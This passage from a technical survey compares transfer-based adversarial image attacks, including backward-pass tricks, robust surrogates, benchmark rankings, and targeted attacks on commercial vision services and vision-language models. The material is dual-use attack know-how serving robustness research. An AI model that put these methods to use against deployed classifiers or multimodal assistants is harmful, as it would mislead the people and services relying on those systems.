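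The fine-tuning follows the gradient of the chosen label's logit, as the logit loss does, but through the features of a middle layer. It doesn't use cross-entropy, so the improvement isn't evidence that cross-entropy works well. A short final phase with a better objective can apparently make up for most of what cross-entropy missed during the first 160 steps, but the gap barely closes with VGG-16 as the surrogate.

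### Changing the route back through the network

The methods in this group change the factors that the chain rule multiplies together inside the network, so the attacker no longer follows the true gradient. They don't alter the image or the surrogate's predictions.

The skip gradient method (SGM) uses the shortcut connections in networks such as ResNet-50. Each block adds a correction to its input, $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_i(z_i)$, so the gradient can return by the shortcut or through the correction $f_i$. SGM multiplies the second route by a factor $\gamma$ below one:

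$$\text{ordinary:}\quad 1 + f_i'(z_i) \qquad\qquad \text{SGM:}\quad 1 + \gamma f_i'(z_i)$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a gradient that passes through the corrections of three blocks keeps an eighth of its strength, while one that follows all three shortcuts keeps all of it. This gives more weight to gradients that reach the early layers directly. Wei and colleagues suggest that these layers hold features that transfer well, and that this may be why ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which both have shortcuts, are better surrogates than VGG-16 and Inception-v3.

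The ReLU function replaces negative signals with zero, so it normally blocks the gradient wherever the signal was negative. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) lets the gradient through as if ReLU were not there. The backward propagation attack (BPA) instead uses the derivative of SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which lets part of the gradient through.

| Signal entering ReLU | Ordinary factor | LinBP | BPA |
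|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |
| +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |

BPA also changes max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring signals. If the signals are 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0, the ordinary gradient goes entirely to the first, although the second was almost as large. BPA uses a softmax to divide the gradient into shares of about 0.44, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.06.

In the benchmark, Wang and colleagues combined each of these methods with momentum and ran untargeted attacks for ten steps. The table gives success rates in percent.

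| Method | Average with the surrogate | Average over the 12 other models | VGG-16 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone | 38.3 | 33.1 | 57.9 | 28.1 |
| SGM | 46.5 | 42.1 | 73.2 | 41.9 |
| LinBP | 46.6 | 42.1 | 87.7 | 37.2 |
| Input diversity | 49.6 | 45.6 | 71.0 | 45.3 |
| BPA | 66.5 | 64.0 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

SGM and LinBP perform almost as well as input diversity, and BPA performs much better than all three. BPA also beats variance tuning by 15 points on the other models, although it computes one gradient per step instead of 21. For untargeted attacks, changing the backward pass works at least as well as simple image alterations.

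The benchmark does not test SGM, LinBP or BPA on targeted attacks, and inferring their targeted performance from these results would be risky. A step that departs from the true gradient can still push an image out of its class, but may be less reliable at moving the image toward one particular label.

### Slightly robust surrogates

The attacker can use a surrogate that already has a better gradient instead of correcting an ordinary network's gradient. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon used versions of ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images as surrogates. A robustness parameter limits the overall length of the perturbations used in training, and the best values were tiny. At 0.1, the training perturbations are more than 200 times shorter than the attack perturbations, which have a length of about 24.

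The table gives targeted success rates in percent after 300 steps with momentum, smoothing and input diversity. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

| Loss and robustness of the surrogate | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 0 | 9.6 | 40.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Logit loss, 0 | 40.0 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Cross-entropy, 0.1 | 59.4 | 78.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
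| Logit loss, 0.1 | 78.8 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Cross-entropy, 1 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| Logit loss, 1 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Making the surrogate slightly robust roughly doubles the logit loss's success on VGG-16 and raises it more than eightfold on ViT. The logit loss's advantage over cross-entropy also depends on the surrogate. At a robustness of 1, cross-entropy does better on seven of the eight convolutional victims, although the logit loss still does better on ViT and CLIP. Slight robustness also improves untargeted transfer to all the convolutional victims.

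To find out why, Springer and colleagues altered pictures until the surrogate's last-layer features matched those of an unrelated picture, then checked whether the victim's features matched too. With an ordinary surrogate, the victim's features often did not match, even when the victim was another convolutional network. With ViT as the victim, the average cosine similarity was 0.07 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.21 for one with a robustness of 0.5 and 0.09 for one with a robustness of 5. For each type of victim, similarity and targeted success peaked at about the same surrogate robustness.

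Their explanation is that slightly robust networks rely on features that all the other networks use to some extent, while very robust networks ignore the fragile features that ordinary networks also depend on. This fits the view that a chosen label transfers through shared features. Comparing whole sets of features also gives stronger evidence than a success rate, which is based on a single label.

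The effect is less consistent at lower robustness. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, a surrogate with a robustness of 0.01 raised the logit loss's targeted success rate from 9.1% to 26.1% on Inception-v3 but lowered it from 61.9% to 55.9% on VGG-16.

### Targeted results side by side

Liu, Peng and colleagues compared several attacks using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with ten chosen labels and 15 victims, five of them trained to be more robust. One of the attacks, the intrinsic adversarial attack (IAA), is related to SGM and BPA. It replaces ReLU with a smooth function and rescales the corrections in ResNet's blocks. This changes the surrogate's predictions as well as its backward pass, so IAA is only a rough stand-in for the methods above. The table gives average targeted success rates in percent.

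| Attack | All 15 victims | ViT | Victim trained on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-universality | 26.8 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| IAA | 40.5 | 15.9 | 2.4 |
| Object-based inputs | 54.2 | 37.6 | 9.6 |
| Slightly robust surrogate | 54.6 | 45.6 | 31.7 |
| CFM | 71.5 | 56.3 | 26.5 |
| S4ST | 77.7 | 69.1 | 28.3 |

IAA apparently used no altered images, yet it beats self-universality, which includes input diversity. Changing the network's internal computation can therefore help targeted attacks transfer, possibly more than simple resizing does. But IAA falls 14 points behind object-based inputs and 37 behind S4ST, and its settings were tuned with 5,000 images and access to victim models, neither of which S4ST used.

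The slightly robust surrogate does best on the victim trained on adversarial images, even though it uses only ordinary input diversity. Since the surrogate and the image alteration are separate choices, an attacker could combine a slightly robust network with S4ST's scaling, or run S4ST with BPA's backward pass. Testing each change alone and together, in both targeted and untargeted attacks, would show whether they remove the same surrogate-specific part of the gradient.

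## Does a method's rank for untargeted attacks predict its rank for targeted ones?

A method's rank for untargeted attacks roughly predicts its rank for targeted ones, but not well enough to choose a method by. In the 2026 benchmark, the methods with the highest untargeted success rates tend to have high targeted rates too. But five methods with untargeted rates within about 3 percentage points of each other have targeted rates ranging from 2% to 25%. The benchmark has no targeted results for its gradient methods, so the evidence about those methods comes from smaller tests.

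### Nine methods tested on both goals

Wang and colleagues tested most methods for only one goal, untargeted or targeted attack, but also ran some of the stronger untargeted methods as targeted attacks for comparison. The table gives the published average success rates in percent.

| Method | How it works | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Combines many transformations of the image with random noise | 91.2 | 37.7 |
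| L2T | Learns at each step which combination of transformations to apply | 76.4 | 56.6 |
| DeCoWA | Warps the image as if it were printed on rubber | 74.4 | 23.8 |
| MBA | Fine-tunes the surrogate once, then attacks several models sampled from around its weights | 74.1 | 40.5 |
| BSR | Cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them | 74.0 | 23.6 |
| STM | Mixes the image with a copy that another network has redrawn in a different style | 73.0 | 17.6 |
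| BFA | Suppresses the middle-layer features that the surrogate relies on and strengthens others | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| AdaEA | Attacks several surrogates, adjusting their weights and reducing conflicts between their gradients | 67.1 | 8.0 |
| ILPD | Weakens the perturbation in a middle layer by mixing in features of the original image | 63.3 | 1.6 |

(The individual results for BFA average 71.1, so the published 71.6 seems to be a slip.)

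These averages include the models that supplied the gradients. The benchmark lists four surrogates for its untargeted ensemble attacks, which include MBA and AdaEA, and only ResNet-50 for the other methods here. A fairer comparison uses only the four vision transformers and five defences, which supplied no gradients to any method. The next table gives averages for all nine models and for the transformers alone.

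| Method | Nine models, untargeted | Nine models, targeted | Transformers, untargeted | Transformers, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 87.7 | 36.9 | 94.8 | 23.2 |
| L2T | 68.2 | 43.0 | 79.6 | 73.7 |
| DeCoWA | 64.9 | 16.8 | 70.5 | 30.9 |
| STM | 64.9 | 8.7 | 71.9 | 13.7 |
| BSR | 64.4 | 15.4 | 77.1 | 30.1 |
| MBA | 63.0 | 24.5 | 71.0 | 40.7 |
| BFA | 61.7 | 2.1 | 73.5 | 3.7 |
| AdaEA | 52.6 | 0.0 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
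| ILPD | 52.2 | 0.5 | 60.6 | 0.9 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the untargeted and targeted rankings is 0.90 for the published averages, 0.85 for the nine models and 0.50 for the transformers. Adding SVRE and the plain ensemble, which the benchmark also includes for both goals, changes the last two figures to 0.80 and 0.65. All of these figures are imprecise because there are so few methods.

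Much of the agreement between the two rankings comes from the methods at the top and bottom. On the nine models, OPS and L2T lead for both goals, and AdaEA and ILPD come last. Among the five methods in between, the correlation is only 0.3. MBA has a lower untargeted rate than DeCoWA, STM and BSR but a clearly higher targeted rate.

### Why the order changes

OPS has by far the highest untargeted rate on the transformers but only the fifth-highest targeted rate. It still ranks second across the nine models because of its results on defences. Its reported targeted rate against the adversarially trained network is 45.2%, while no other method in the benchmark exceeded 0.3%. It also did better on every defence than on any undefended model other than the surrogate. The random noise in OPS may produce perturbations that survive defences built to remove noise. The figures for the defences may instead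 count any wrong label as a success. If so, 45.2% would be unremarkable, because the adversarially trained network gives a wrong label on about 40% of images even under plain untargeted I-FGSM.

BFA and ILPD fail even without transfer, reaching the chosen label on only 24.8% and 14.2% of images on ResNet-50 itself after 300 steps. Both methods came from research on disrupting the original image's features, and disrupting a dog's features doesn't determine which features replace them. Their low targeted rates therefore show that these objectives are poorly suited to targeted attacks, but provide little evidence about transfer. Earlier results for middle-layer attacks showed that objectives that strengthen the chosen class's features work much better.

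AdaEA has a similar problem. It reached the chosen label on 78.2% of images for Inception-v3, 19.9% for ResNet-50, 5.1% for MobileNet-v2 and 0.5% for VGG-16. An untargeted attack can push each surrogate towards a different wrong label, but a targeted attack has to push them all towards the same one. Here a single surrogate seems to have dominated.

L2T, DeCoWA, BSR and STM all change the image before computing the gradient, and none of them depends on a particular goal. All four reached the chosen label on almost every image on ResNet-50, so their differences on other models are differences in transfer. On the transformers, STM has nearly the same untargeted rate as DeCoWA but less than half the targeted rate. STM restyles the image, which alters its textures and colours, while DeCoWA warps it, which alters its geometry. Geometric changes, especially scaling, were also the most useful in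 the tests that led to S4ST, so the gap in targeted rates may not be an accident.

There is less evidence about whether methods designed for targeted attacks also do well at untargeted ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran the untargeted test on images from TTP, a network trained to generate targeted perturbations. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP's images fooled Inception-v3 89.0% of the time and a vision transformer 64.3% of the time, compared with 69.8% and 36.9% for input diversity. But the rates were higher still, at 97.8% and 82.1%, for CDA, a generator trained only to cause errors.

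### The benchmark's text and its numbers

In Wang and colleagues' results, the four input methods designed for targeted attacks average 20.7%, while the five borrowed from untargeted attacks average 31.9%. They nevertheless write that the targeted methods generally outperform the untargeted ones.

They also call Everywhere Attack the state of the art, with an average of 41.3%, but L2T averages 56.6% and does at least as well on all 13 models. On Inception-v3, for example, L2T succeeds on 79.4% of images and Everywhere on 44.5%. They may have meant that Everywhere is the best of the four purpose-built methods, which is true.

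Wang and colleagues also conclude that manipulating a network's intermediate features consistently works better for targeted attacks than manipulating its logits, but their results only partly support this. Clean feature mixup reaches 37.7%, compared with 14.8% for the logit loss, while the feature-space fine-tuning they tested averages 13.3%.

The method with the highest targeted average in the benchmark is an untargeted one, but because of these errors, someone who read only the text would conclude that untargeted methods perform poorly when used for targeted attacks.

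### The missing targeted results

The benchmark has only untargeted results for 27 gradient methods, from FGSM to MEF. The 27 methods that change the surrogate or its backward pass have no targeted results either. So the benchmark can't show whether momentum, variance tuning or flatness helps targeted and untargeted attacks equally.

The five input methods it tested for both goals were those with the highest untargeted averages out of 19. The comparison would therefore miss a method that is mediocre at causing errors but excellent at reaching a chosen label.

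Another benchmark, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), fills part of the gap by testing 30 transfer attacks, including momentum, variance tuning, RAP and PGN, on both goals. Its ImageNet tests used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and averaged success over 17 models. SIA, which applies different transformations to different blocks of the image, was the best untargeted attack. The best targeted attack was Bayesian Attack, which Wang and colleagues call MBA. Each came a close second for the other goal, and both were far ahead of the rest.

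When Zheng and colleagues limited the change to each pixel, PGN was the best gradient method for both untargeted and targeted attacks. When they limited the overall length of the perturbation instead, variance tuning was best for untargeted attacks and Nesterov momentum for targeted ones. The best method can therefore depend on how the size of the perturbation is measured.

The BlackboxBench leaderboard also has results for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the eight networks other than the surrogate. "Look-ahead" is the momentum variant that looks ahead by the last gradient alone.

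| Method | VGG-19 surrogate, untargeted | VGG-19 surrogate, targeted | Inception-v3 surrogate, untargeted | Inception-v3 surrogate, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 55.9 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 13.7 |
| Momentum | 57.2 | 39.0 | 47.1 | 16.1 |
| Nesterov momentum | 57.3 | 38.9 | 47.2 | 16.1 |
| Variance tuning | 59.0 | 46.4 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| RAP | 64.3 | 48.5 | 62.3 | 36.2 |
| Look-ahead | 64.8 | 50.1 | 64.4 | 46.0 |

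(The assignment of results to goals is an inference from the adversarially trained victim, on which attacks score about 4% in one group of results and at least 32% in the other.)

The methods rank in the same order in all four columns, apart from the near-tie between the two ordinary forms of momentum. The order is also the same in a second group of targeted results, apparently for the other way of limiting the perturbation. The gains differ much more than the ranks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning adds about 5 points to I-FGSM's untargeted rate and 20 to its targeted rate. On ImageNet, the untargeted gain seemed larger than the targeted one. A chosen label is much easier to reach with ten classes, so these gains may not carry over to 1,000.

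Two ImageNet tests described earlier are also consistent with ranks carrying over among gradient methods. In the ten-step test by Niu and colleagues, the six methods ranked in the same order for both goals, although five of them had targeted success rates of 1.5% or less. In the other test, looking ahead by the last gradient beat the other two forms of momentum for both goals.

Enhanced momentum is an exception. It has the highest untargeted average of the momentum variants in the 2026 benchmark, but it helped little or not at all when Wei and colleagues added it to a strong targeted attack. That attack already used input diversity, whereas most of the tests in which the ranks agreed used gradient methods on their own. The ranks may therefore agree less when methods are combined, as they are in the strongest targeted attacks.

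### Steps and perturbation limits

A test can also create or hide a difference between targeted and untargeted attacks, most clearly through the number of steps it runs. Short runs once made targeted attacks look weaker than they are, and the benchmark avoids this by running them for 300 steps. But it runs untargeted attacks for only ten, which favours some methods over others.

Zheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks for between 10 and 400 steps. Most methods needed about 50 steps to get close to their best result and then levelled off. The three kinds of momentum, and variance tuning combined with momentum, did best at ten steps and got worse afterwards. A ten-step test therefore measures momentum at its best but stops many of its rivals before they level off, while a 300-step targeted test lets momentum's running sum of gradients grow for far too long.

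This decline is partly avoidable. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted the step size during a 50-step run, the momentum attacks matched or beat their ten-step results. For CWA, an ensemble attack with momentum, resetting the running sum to zero every few steps had the same effect. Without such a correction, a researcher comparing targeted and untargeted attacks could mistake poor tuning of a long run for a weakness of momentum in targeted attacks.

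Zheng and colleagues' own comparison has a different flaw. On ImageNet, their untargeted attacks could change a pixel value by up to about 8 levels out of 255 and used cross-entropy, while their targeted attacks could change it by up to about 15 levels and used the logit loss. Each setting is reasonable for its goal, but a change in a method's rank may come from the pixel limit or the loss instead of the goal.

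The limit affects the order even when the goal stays the same. In untargeted tests, four methods that try to change the image's meaningful content gained more than the others from a larger limit and lost more from a smaller one. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a dam. With a limit of about 2.5 levels, LGV, which attacks several fine-tuned versions of the surrogate, made the victim label the dam "groyne", a similar-looking barrier on a beach, while the four content-changing methods failed. At about 10 levels, those four drew the victim's attention away from the dam altogether. As the limit rose further, one of them eventually changed the label to "jellyfish" and then "bubble". Targeted attacks also need to add content, so a small limit could make a method that is good at this look worse than it is.

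Attacks with the same per-pixel limit can differ in how visibly they change an image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared untargeted images with a limit of 16 levels, using several measures of image quality. Adding momentum to I-FGSM roughly doubled the mean squared change, while adding input diversity hardly increased it. Ten graduate students also compared 3,000 pairs of adversarial images and judged those from trained generators to be the most visibly altered. Ranking methods by success rate alone ignores whether one needs a more visible perturbation than another to reach the same rate.

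### Unequal computation and weak baselines

Several recent methods average many gradients per step, and their designers often compare them with older methods that use only one. The comparison of variance tuning and input diversity with equal numbers of copies showed that this can be misleading. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found the same for other input methods. The table shows two sets of untargeted results, in percent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

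| Method | Benchmark average, each method's own settings | Success on VGG-19, five copies each |
|---|---|---|
| Admix (mixes in other pictures) | 56.6 | 83.5 |
| Input diversity | 49.6 | 99.1 |
| Scaled pixel values | 47.9 | 85.6 |
| Translation | 38.8 | 96.1 |

Admix goes from first to last, and translation from last to second. Other differences may explain some of this, since the benchmark adds momentum, uses fewer steps and averages over different victim models. But a method's untargeted rank clearly depends on how much computation the competing methods get. The problem is worse when different studies test untargeted and targeted attacks with different settings, as happened with variance tuning.

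Another common practice is to add a new method A to an existing attack B and compare the result only with B. This shows that A improves B, but not that it does so more than an older method C would. The paper that introduced translation, for instance, did not compare it directly with input diversity, although both alter the image. Wang and colleagues found many cases in which a newer method did worse than an older one that its designers could have tested. For example, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM do much worse in untargeted attacks than the older variance tuning.

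The methods that rank highest individually also don't always make the best combination. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of untargeted attacks. The best pair, at 78.5%, combined SIA with a simple attack on the summed logits of several networks. It beat the pair of SIA and Bayesian Attack, the two top-ranked individual methods. The researchers did not test pairs of targeted attacks, where combinations matter most.

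### Victims, weights and saved files

Four of the benchmark's five defences each hold every targeted attack in the first table, except OPS, to a success rate below 3%. These four are included in the 13-model average, so they shrink the differences between methods. L2T leads DeCoWA by 33 points on all 13 models and by 47 points without the four. OPS gets about 13 of its 37.7 points from them, so its unusual result against these defences has a lot of influence on its average.

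For untargeted attacks, by contrast, the errors that defended models make even on unaltered images inflate the averages. Reporting defended and undefended models separately, and subtracting each model's errors on unaltered images, would remove most of this distortion.

The choice of defence also changes how methods rank on untargeted attacks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that CDA fooled DiffPure on 62.0% of images but NRP on only 3.9%, while looking ahead by the last gradient fooled DiffPure on 20.4% and NRP on 93.3%. NRP learned to remove smooth, large-scale patterns like those CDA produces, while DiffPure is better at removing fine noise. Since changing the defence can reverse the ranking within one goal, a different ranking for the other goal would not be surprising. A comparison of the two goals therefore needs the same victims for both.

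*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) makes a related criticism, arguing that most tests of attacks without access to the victim use weak defences, and that their conclusions do not hold against stronger ones. *TransferBench* makes a similar argument about attacks that combine several surrogates with a few queries to the victim. It tests them in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with different surrogates and robust victims.

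Two studies that both use "ResNet-50" may be attacking networks with different weights. Torchvision, the standard software library for these models, now offers newer weights trained with stronger image alterations, and Wang and colleagues recommend them because they are more robust. If the benchmark used these weights, that might help explain why its targeted rates with the logit loss are so much lower than those of Zhao, Liu and Larson. In earlier tests, slight changes in a surrogate's robustness greatly affected targeted transfer, so different weights could easily also change how methods rank.

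Wang and colleagues also recommend saving each adversarial image as an ordinary file before testing it, because an attacker would normally have to. During an attack, a pixel value can be 100.4, but a PNG file can store only 100 or 101. Rounding changes each value by at most half a level, which is small compared with a limit of 16. JPEG compression changes the image more and tends to remove fine patterns, so it would probably weaken methods that rely on them. Neither benchmark measures whether saving the images affects targeted and untargeted attacks differently.

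Chance matters less than these choices, but it makes close results hard to rank. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated their untargeted tests five times, and the standard deviations of the success rates were at most 1.3 points. Zheng and colleagues found that the order of the methods stayed the same across five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The half-point gap between DeCoWA, STM and BSR on the nine models is best treated as a tie. The targeted gap between MBA and BFA is far too large to be due to chance.

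### An experiment that would answer the question

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps and giving methods of the same kind equal settings. They applied this to untargeted attacks and left chosen labels mostly to future work. A direct test of rank would extend it to both goals:

1. Run all 27 gradient methods on the same 1,000 pictures for both goals, once on their own and once with input diversity. Use cross-entropy for untargeted attacks and the logit loss for targeted ones, with the same perturbation limit.
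2. Give every attack 3,000 gradients per image. That allows momentum 3,000 steps and variance tuning, with 21 gradients per step, about 143.
3. Save the image at regular intervals as a PNG file and plot success against both steps and gradients. Choose each method's stopping point on one group of victim models and report its success on another.
4. Score the targeted images for any error as well as for the chosen label, and list undefended and defended victims separately.
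5. Compute the rank correlation between the goals, and compare it with the correlation between different groups of victims within one goal.

The last comparison matters because the methods' ranking always varies somewhat. A correlation of 0.8 between the untargeted and targeted rankings would be little evidence that the goal affects rank if the rankings on two groups of victim models also correlated at only 0.8.

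The whole experiment would take a moderate amount of computing time, five or six days per surrogate on one graphics card. This estimate is based on the S4ST tests, where an attack without image alterations took 1.24 seconds for 900 steps on one image. The experiment should include at least three surrogates, because several methods that work well on ResNet-50 hardly work on VGG-16.

The runs with input diversity would be the most informative. If PGN and variance tuning still beat momentum in those runs when all three use the same number of gradients, averaging nearby gradients helps targeted attacks transfer in a way that input diversity does not. If their lead disappeared for targeted attacks but not for untargeted ones, an untargeted ranking would be a poor guide to choosing a gradient method for a targeted attack.

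## Do the findings hold outside ImageNet classifiers?

The main findings do hold, as far as researchers have tested them. On commercial image services and in speech recognition, a chosen output is still harder to transfer than an arbitrary error. Altering the image also still helps targeted attacks. There is less evidence on momentum and averaging, and much of it is noisy. Outside classification, a targeted attack can also partly succeed, because a sentence can match part of the attacker's goal.

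### Commercial image recognition

Zhao, Liu and Larson tested the logit loss on Google Cloud Vision, which lists up to ten labels per image, each with a confidence of at least 50%. The list included the attack's target label for 18% of images and lacked the true label for 51%. The researchers used only images that the service had originally labelled correctly, and they treated labels with similar meanings as the same because the service doesn't use ImageNet's label set.

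Under these rules, an image can pass the targeted test but fail the untargeted one. This happens, for example, when an attack on a dog picture aims for "cannon" and the classifier's list contains both "dog" and "cannon". Both rules therefore make the gap look smaller than it would on a classifier that gives one label. All the images were also made to produce a chosen label, and an attack built only to cause errors might have exceeded 51%.

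Zhao, Zhang and colleagues later ran such untargeted attacks on the same service, with 100 images per attack. They counted any change in the top label as a success, so even a change from "dog" to "carnivore" would count. The table compares their results with those on VGG-19, in percent.

| Untargeted attack | VGG-19 | Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 72.7 | 55 |
| Momentum | 78.1 | 61 |
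| Nesterov momentum | 82.7 | 63 |
| Look-ahead by the last gradient | 87.7 | 59 |
| Variance tuning | 92.5 | 61 |
| Input diversity | 99.1 | 65 |
| Admix | 83.5 | 67 |

With 100 images, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so this test can't rank the seven attacks. The results suggest, though, that the large differences on VGG-19 shrink on a system whose architecture and training data are unknown. Only the trained generators clearly stood out. Four generators built to cause errors reached 80% to 94%, while TTP, which generates targeted perturbations, changed the top label on 67% of images.

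Liu, Peng and colleagues tested targeted attacks on three commercial services, using five target labels and 500 altered images per service. They counted an attack as successful if the service returned the target label or a listed equivalent. The figures are targeted success rates in percent.

| Attack | Google | Azure | Baidu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean feature mixup | 39.0 | 58.6 | 85.0 | 60.9 |
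| S4ST, one surrogate | 55.0 | 66.8 | 87.0 | 69.6 |
| S4ST, several surrogates | 86.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 91.7 |

Some of the labels accepted as equivalents were loose matches. On Google's service, "snout" counted as a hippopotamus, although the service might well return "snout" for an ordinary picture of a dog. Liu, Peng and colleagues report testing unaltered pictures only on Baidu, where none produced a chosen label. But even if every hippopotamus success on Google was spurious, S4ST with one surrogate must have succeeded on at least 44% of the images for the other four labels.

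That is well above the 18% that Zhao, Liu and Larson achieved with several surrogates. The studies used different target labels, and Google may have changed the service between them. But S4ST's strong image alterations are the most likely reason for most of the difference, since they had a similarly large effect on ImageNet models.

### Detectors, X-rays and faces

Images altered with S4ST also affected object detectors, which locate objects in a picture as well as classify them. Liu, Peng and colleagues altered 1,000 images to make classifiers label them "Model T", then ran three detectors on them. The detectors found at least one car in 9% to 10% of the unaltered images and in 38% to 65% of the altered ones.

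In a test on chest X-rays, the goal was to make healthy-looking hearts appear enlarged. The victim models classified images only as positive or negative for this condition, so targeted and untargeted attacks on a negative image had the same goal, a positive result. The paper measured success by the drop in AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one. S4ST lowered AUC more than the other attacks did, with the same transformation settings as for photographs.

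Face verification also has two possible answers, "same person" and "different people". For each pair of pictures showing different people, the attack altered one picture to make its features more similar to the other's, and S4ST again did better than the alternatives. But Liu, Peng and colleagues had to simplify the method because face models tolerate less change, since face pictures are usually cropped to a standard size and the models train with few image alterations.

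S4ST's settings for photographs were chosen using only the surrogate to estimate transfer. On faces, the correlation between this estimate and actual transfer was only 0.37. It rose to 0.78 when the attack kept only the basic scaling, and to 0.97 when the estimate was also based on scaling alone. Scaling therefore remains useful for faces, but the blocks and colour changes that helped on photographs do not necessarily help on faces.

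### What a target is when the answer is text

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in free text, so the attacker has no fixed list of labels to choose from. The usual solution is to choose a target picture. A surrogate encoder $f$ turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places pictures with similar content close together. The attack then makes the embedding of the altered picture as similar as possible to that of the target picture $x_t$:

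$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(f(x + \delta),\, f(x_t)\big)$$

The attacker hopes that a victim model with a different encoder will describe the target picture. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also matches the embeddings of captions for the target picture.

Whether such an attack counts as successful depends on how much of the target the answer must contain. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether the answer carried the target's meaning. They also counted matches between the answer and keywords that people had written for each target picture. The table gives success rates in percent for their attack, M-Attack-V2, on the same 100 image pairs.

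| Victim | A quarter of the keywords | Half | All | Judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 48 | 16 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99 | 88 | 48 | 97 |

The success rate on GPT-6 Astra falls from 69% to 20% when the same images are judged by a stricter test. If the target image shows a dog catching a ball on a beach, the answer "a dog outdoors" may pass the loosest test and fail the strictest. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies judge answers in the same way.

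Liu, Peng and colleagues avoided open-ended judgement by asking each model to describe the picture and then pick one of six labels: the true label, the target label and four random ones. Images altered with S4ST led four models to pick the target label 58.2% of the time when the attack used one surrogate model and 83.8% when it used several. The one model they checked on unaltered pictures never picked the target label. This test still hides partial successes. One picture of a snake, altered with "cannon" as the target, led a model to describe a frog in front of a cannon and pick "tailed frog". The score records only a failure, although the attack succeeded as an untargeted attack and half succeeded as a targeted one.

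### Do steadier gradients help against vision-language models?

M-Attack, the predecessor of M-Attack-V2, compares a random crop of the altered image with a random crop of the target at every step. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of successive crops in the area they share, and found it was close to zero even when the crops overlapped heavily. Even with the target crop held fixed, it fell below 0.1 once the overlap dropped below 80%.

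They attribute this mainly to how vision transformers cut the picture into a fixed grid of patches. A small shift changes the content of every patch, and attention spreads the change through the whole network. ResNet-50's gradients, by contrast, kept a similar pattern when the crops overlapped. Gradient smoothing assumes that the gradient shifts along with the picture, which seems much less suitable when the surrogate is a transformer.

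M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of several crops at each step. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one crop's gradient and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the deviations of different crops from their common mean, the variance of an average over $K$ crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With 20 crops and no correlation, the variance falls to a twentieth of the original. With a correlation of 0.1, the bound for 20 crops is about 0.15 of the original, and adding more crops can't bring it below 0.1. The formula also covers only variation between crops. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the surrogate makes on every crop, because that error is part of the mean.

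In M-Attack-V2, the cosine between successive gradients rose to about 0.2. Zhao, Li and colleagues then removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed. The figures are targeted success rates in percent, as judged by a language model.

| Attack | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 58 | 68 |
| Without averaging over crops | 44 | 57 |
| Without momentum | 46 | 70 |

Averaging seems to help on both models and momentum on only one, but these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. In the paper's main comparison, the full attack scored 76% on GPT-6 Luna and 60% on GPT-6 Astra, so its score on one model differed by 18 points between runs. Success on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rose from about 60% to 70% as the number of crops increased, which is better evidence for averaging.

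This attack's momentum is also nonstandard. It comes from Adam, a method from network training that divides each pixel's average gradient by the typical size of that pixel's recent gradients. For the earlier pixel with gradients of 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, the equally weighted average is 0.15 and the root-mean-square size is 0.34, so Adam moves the pixel by 0.44 of a full step. Ordinary momentum uses only the average's sign and moves the pixel by a full step. Adam therefore combines momentum with a form of gradient rescaling.

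A comparison on three older models separates the two effects:

| Step | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the current gradient | 98 | 46 | 90 |
| Ordinary momentum | 96 | 57 | 87 |
| Adam | 99 | 67 | 97 |

Ordinary momentum helped on Claude 3.7 and made little difference on the other two. Adam did best on all three, so its rescaling of the gradient may matter more than its momentum. This resembles the ImageNet results, in which momentum alone did little for targeted attacks and rescaling sometimes helped considerably.

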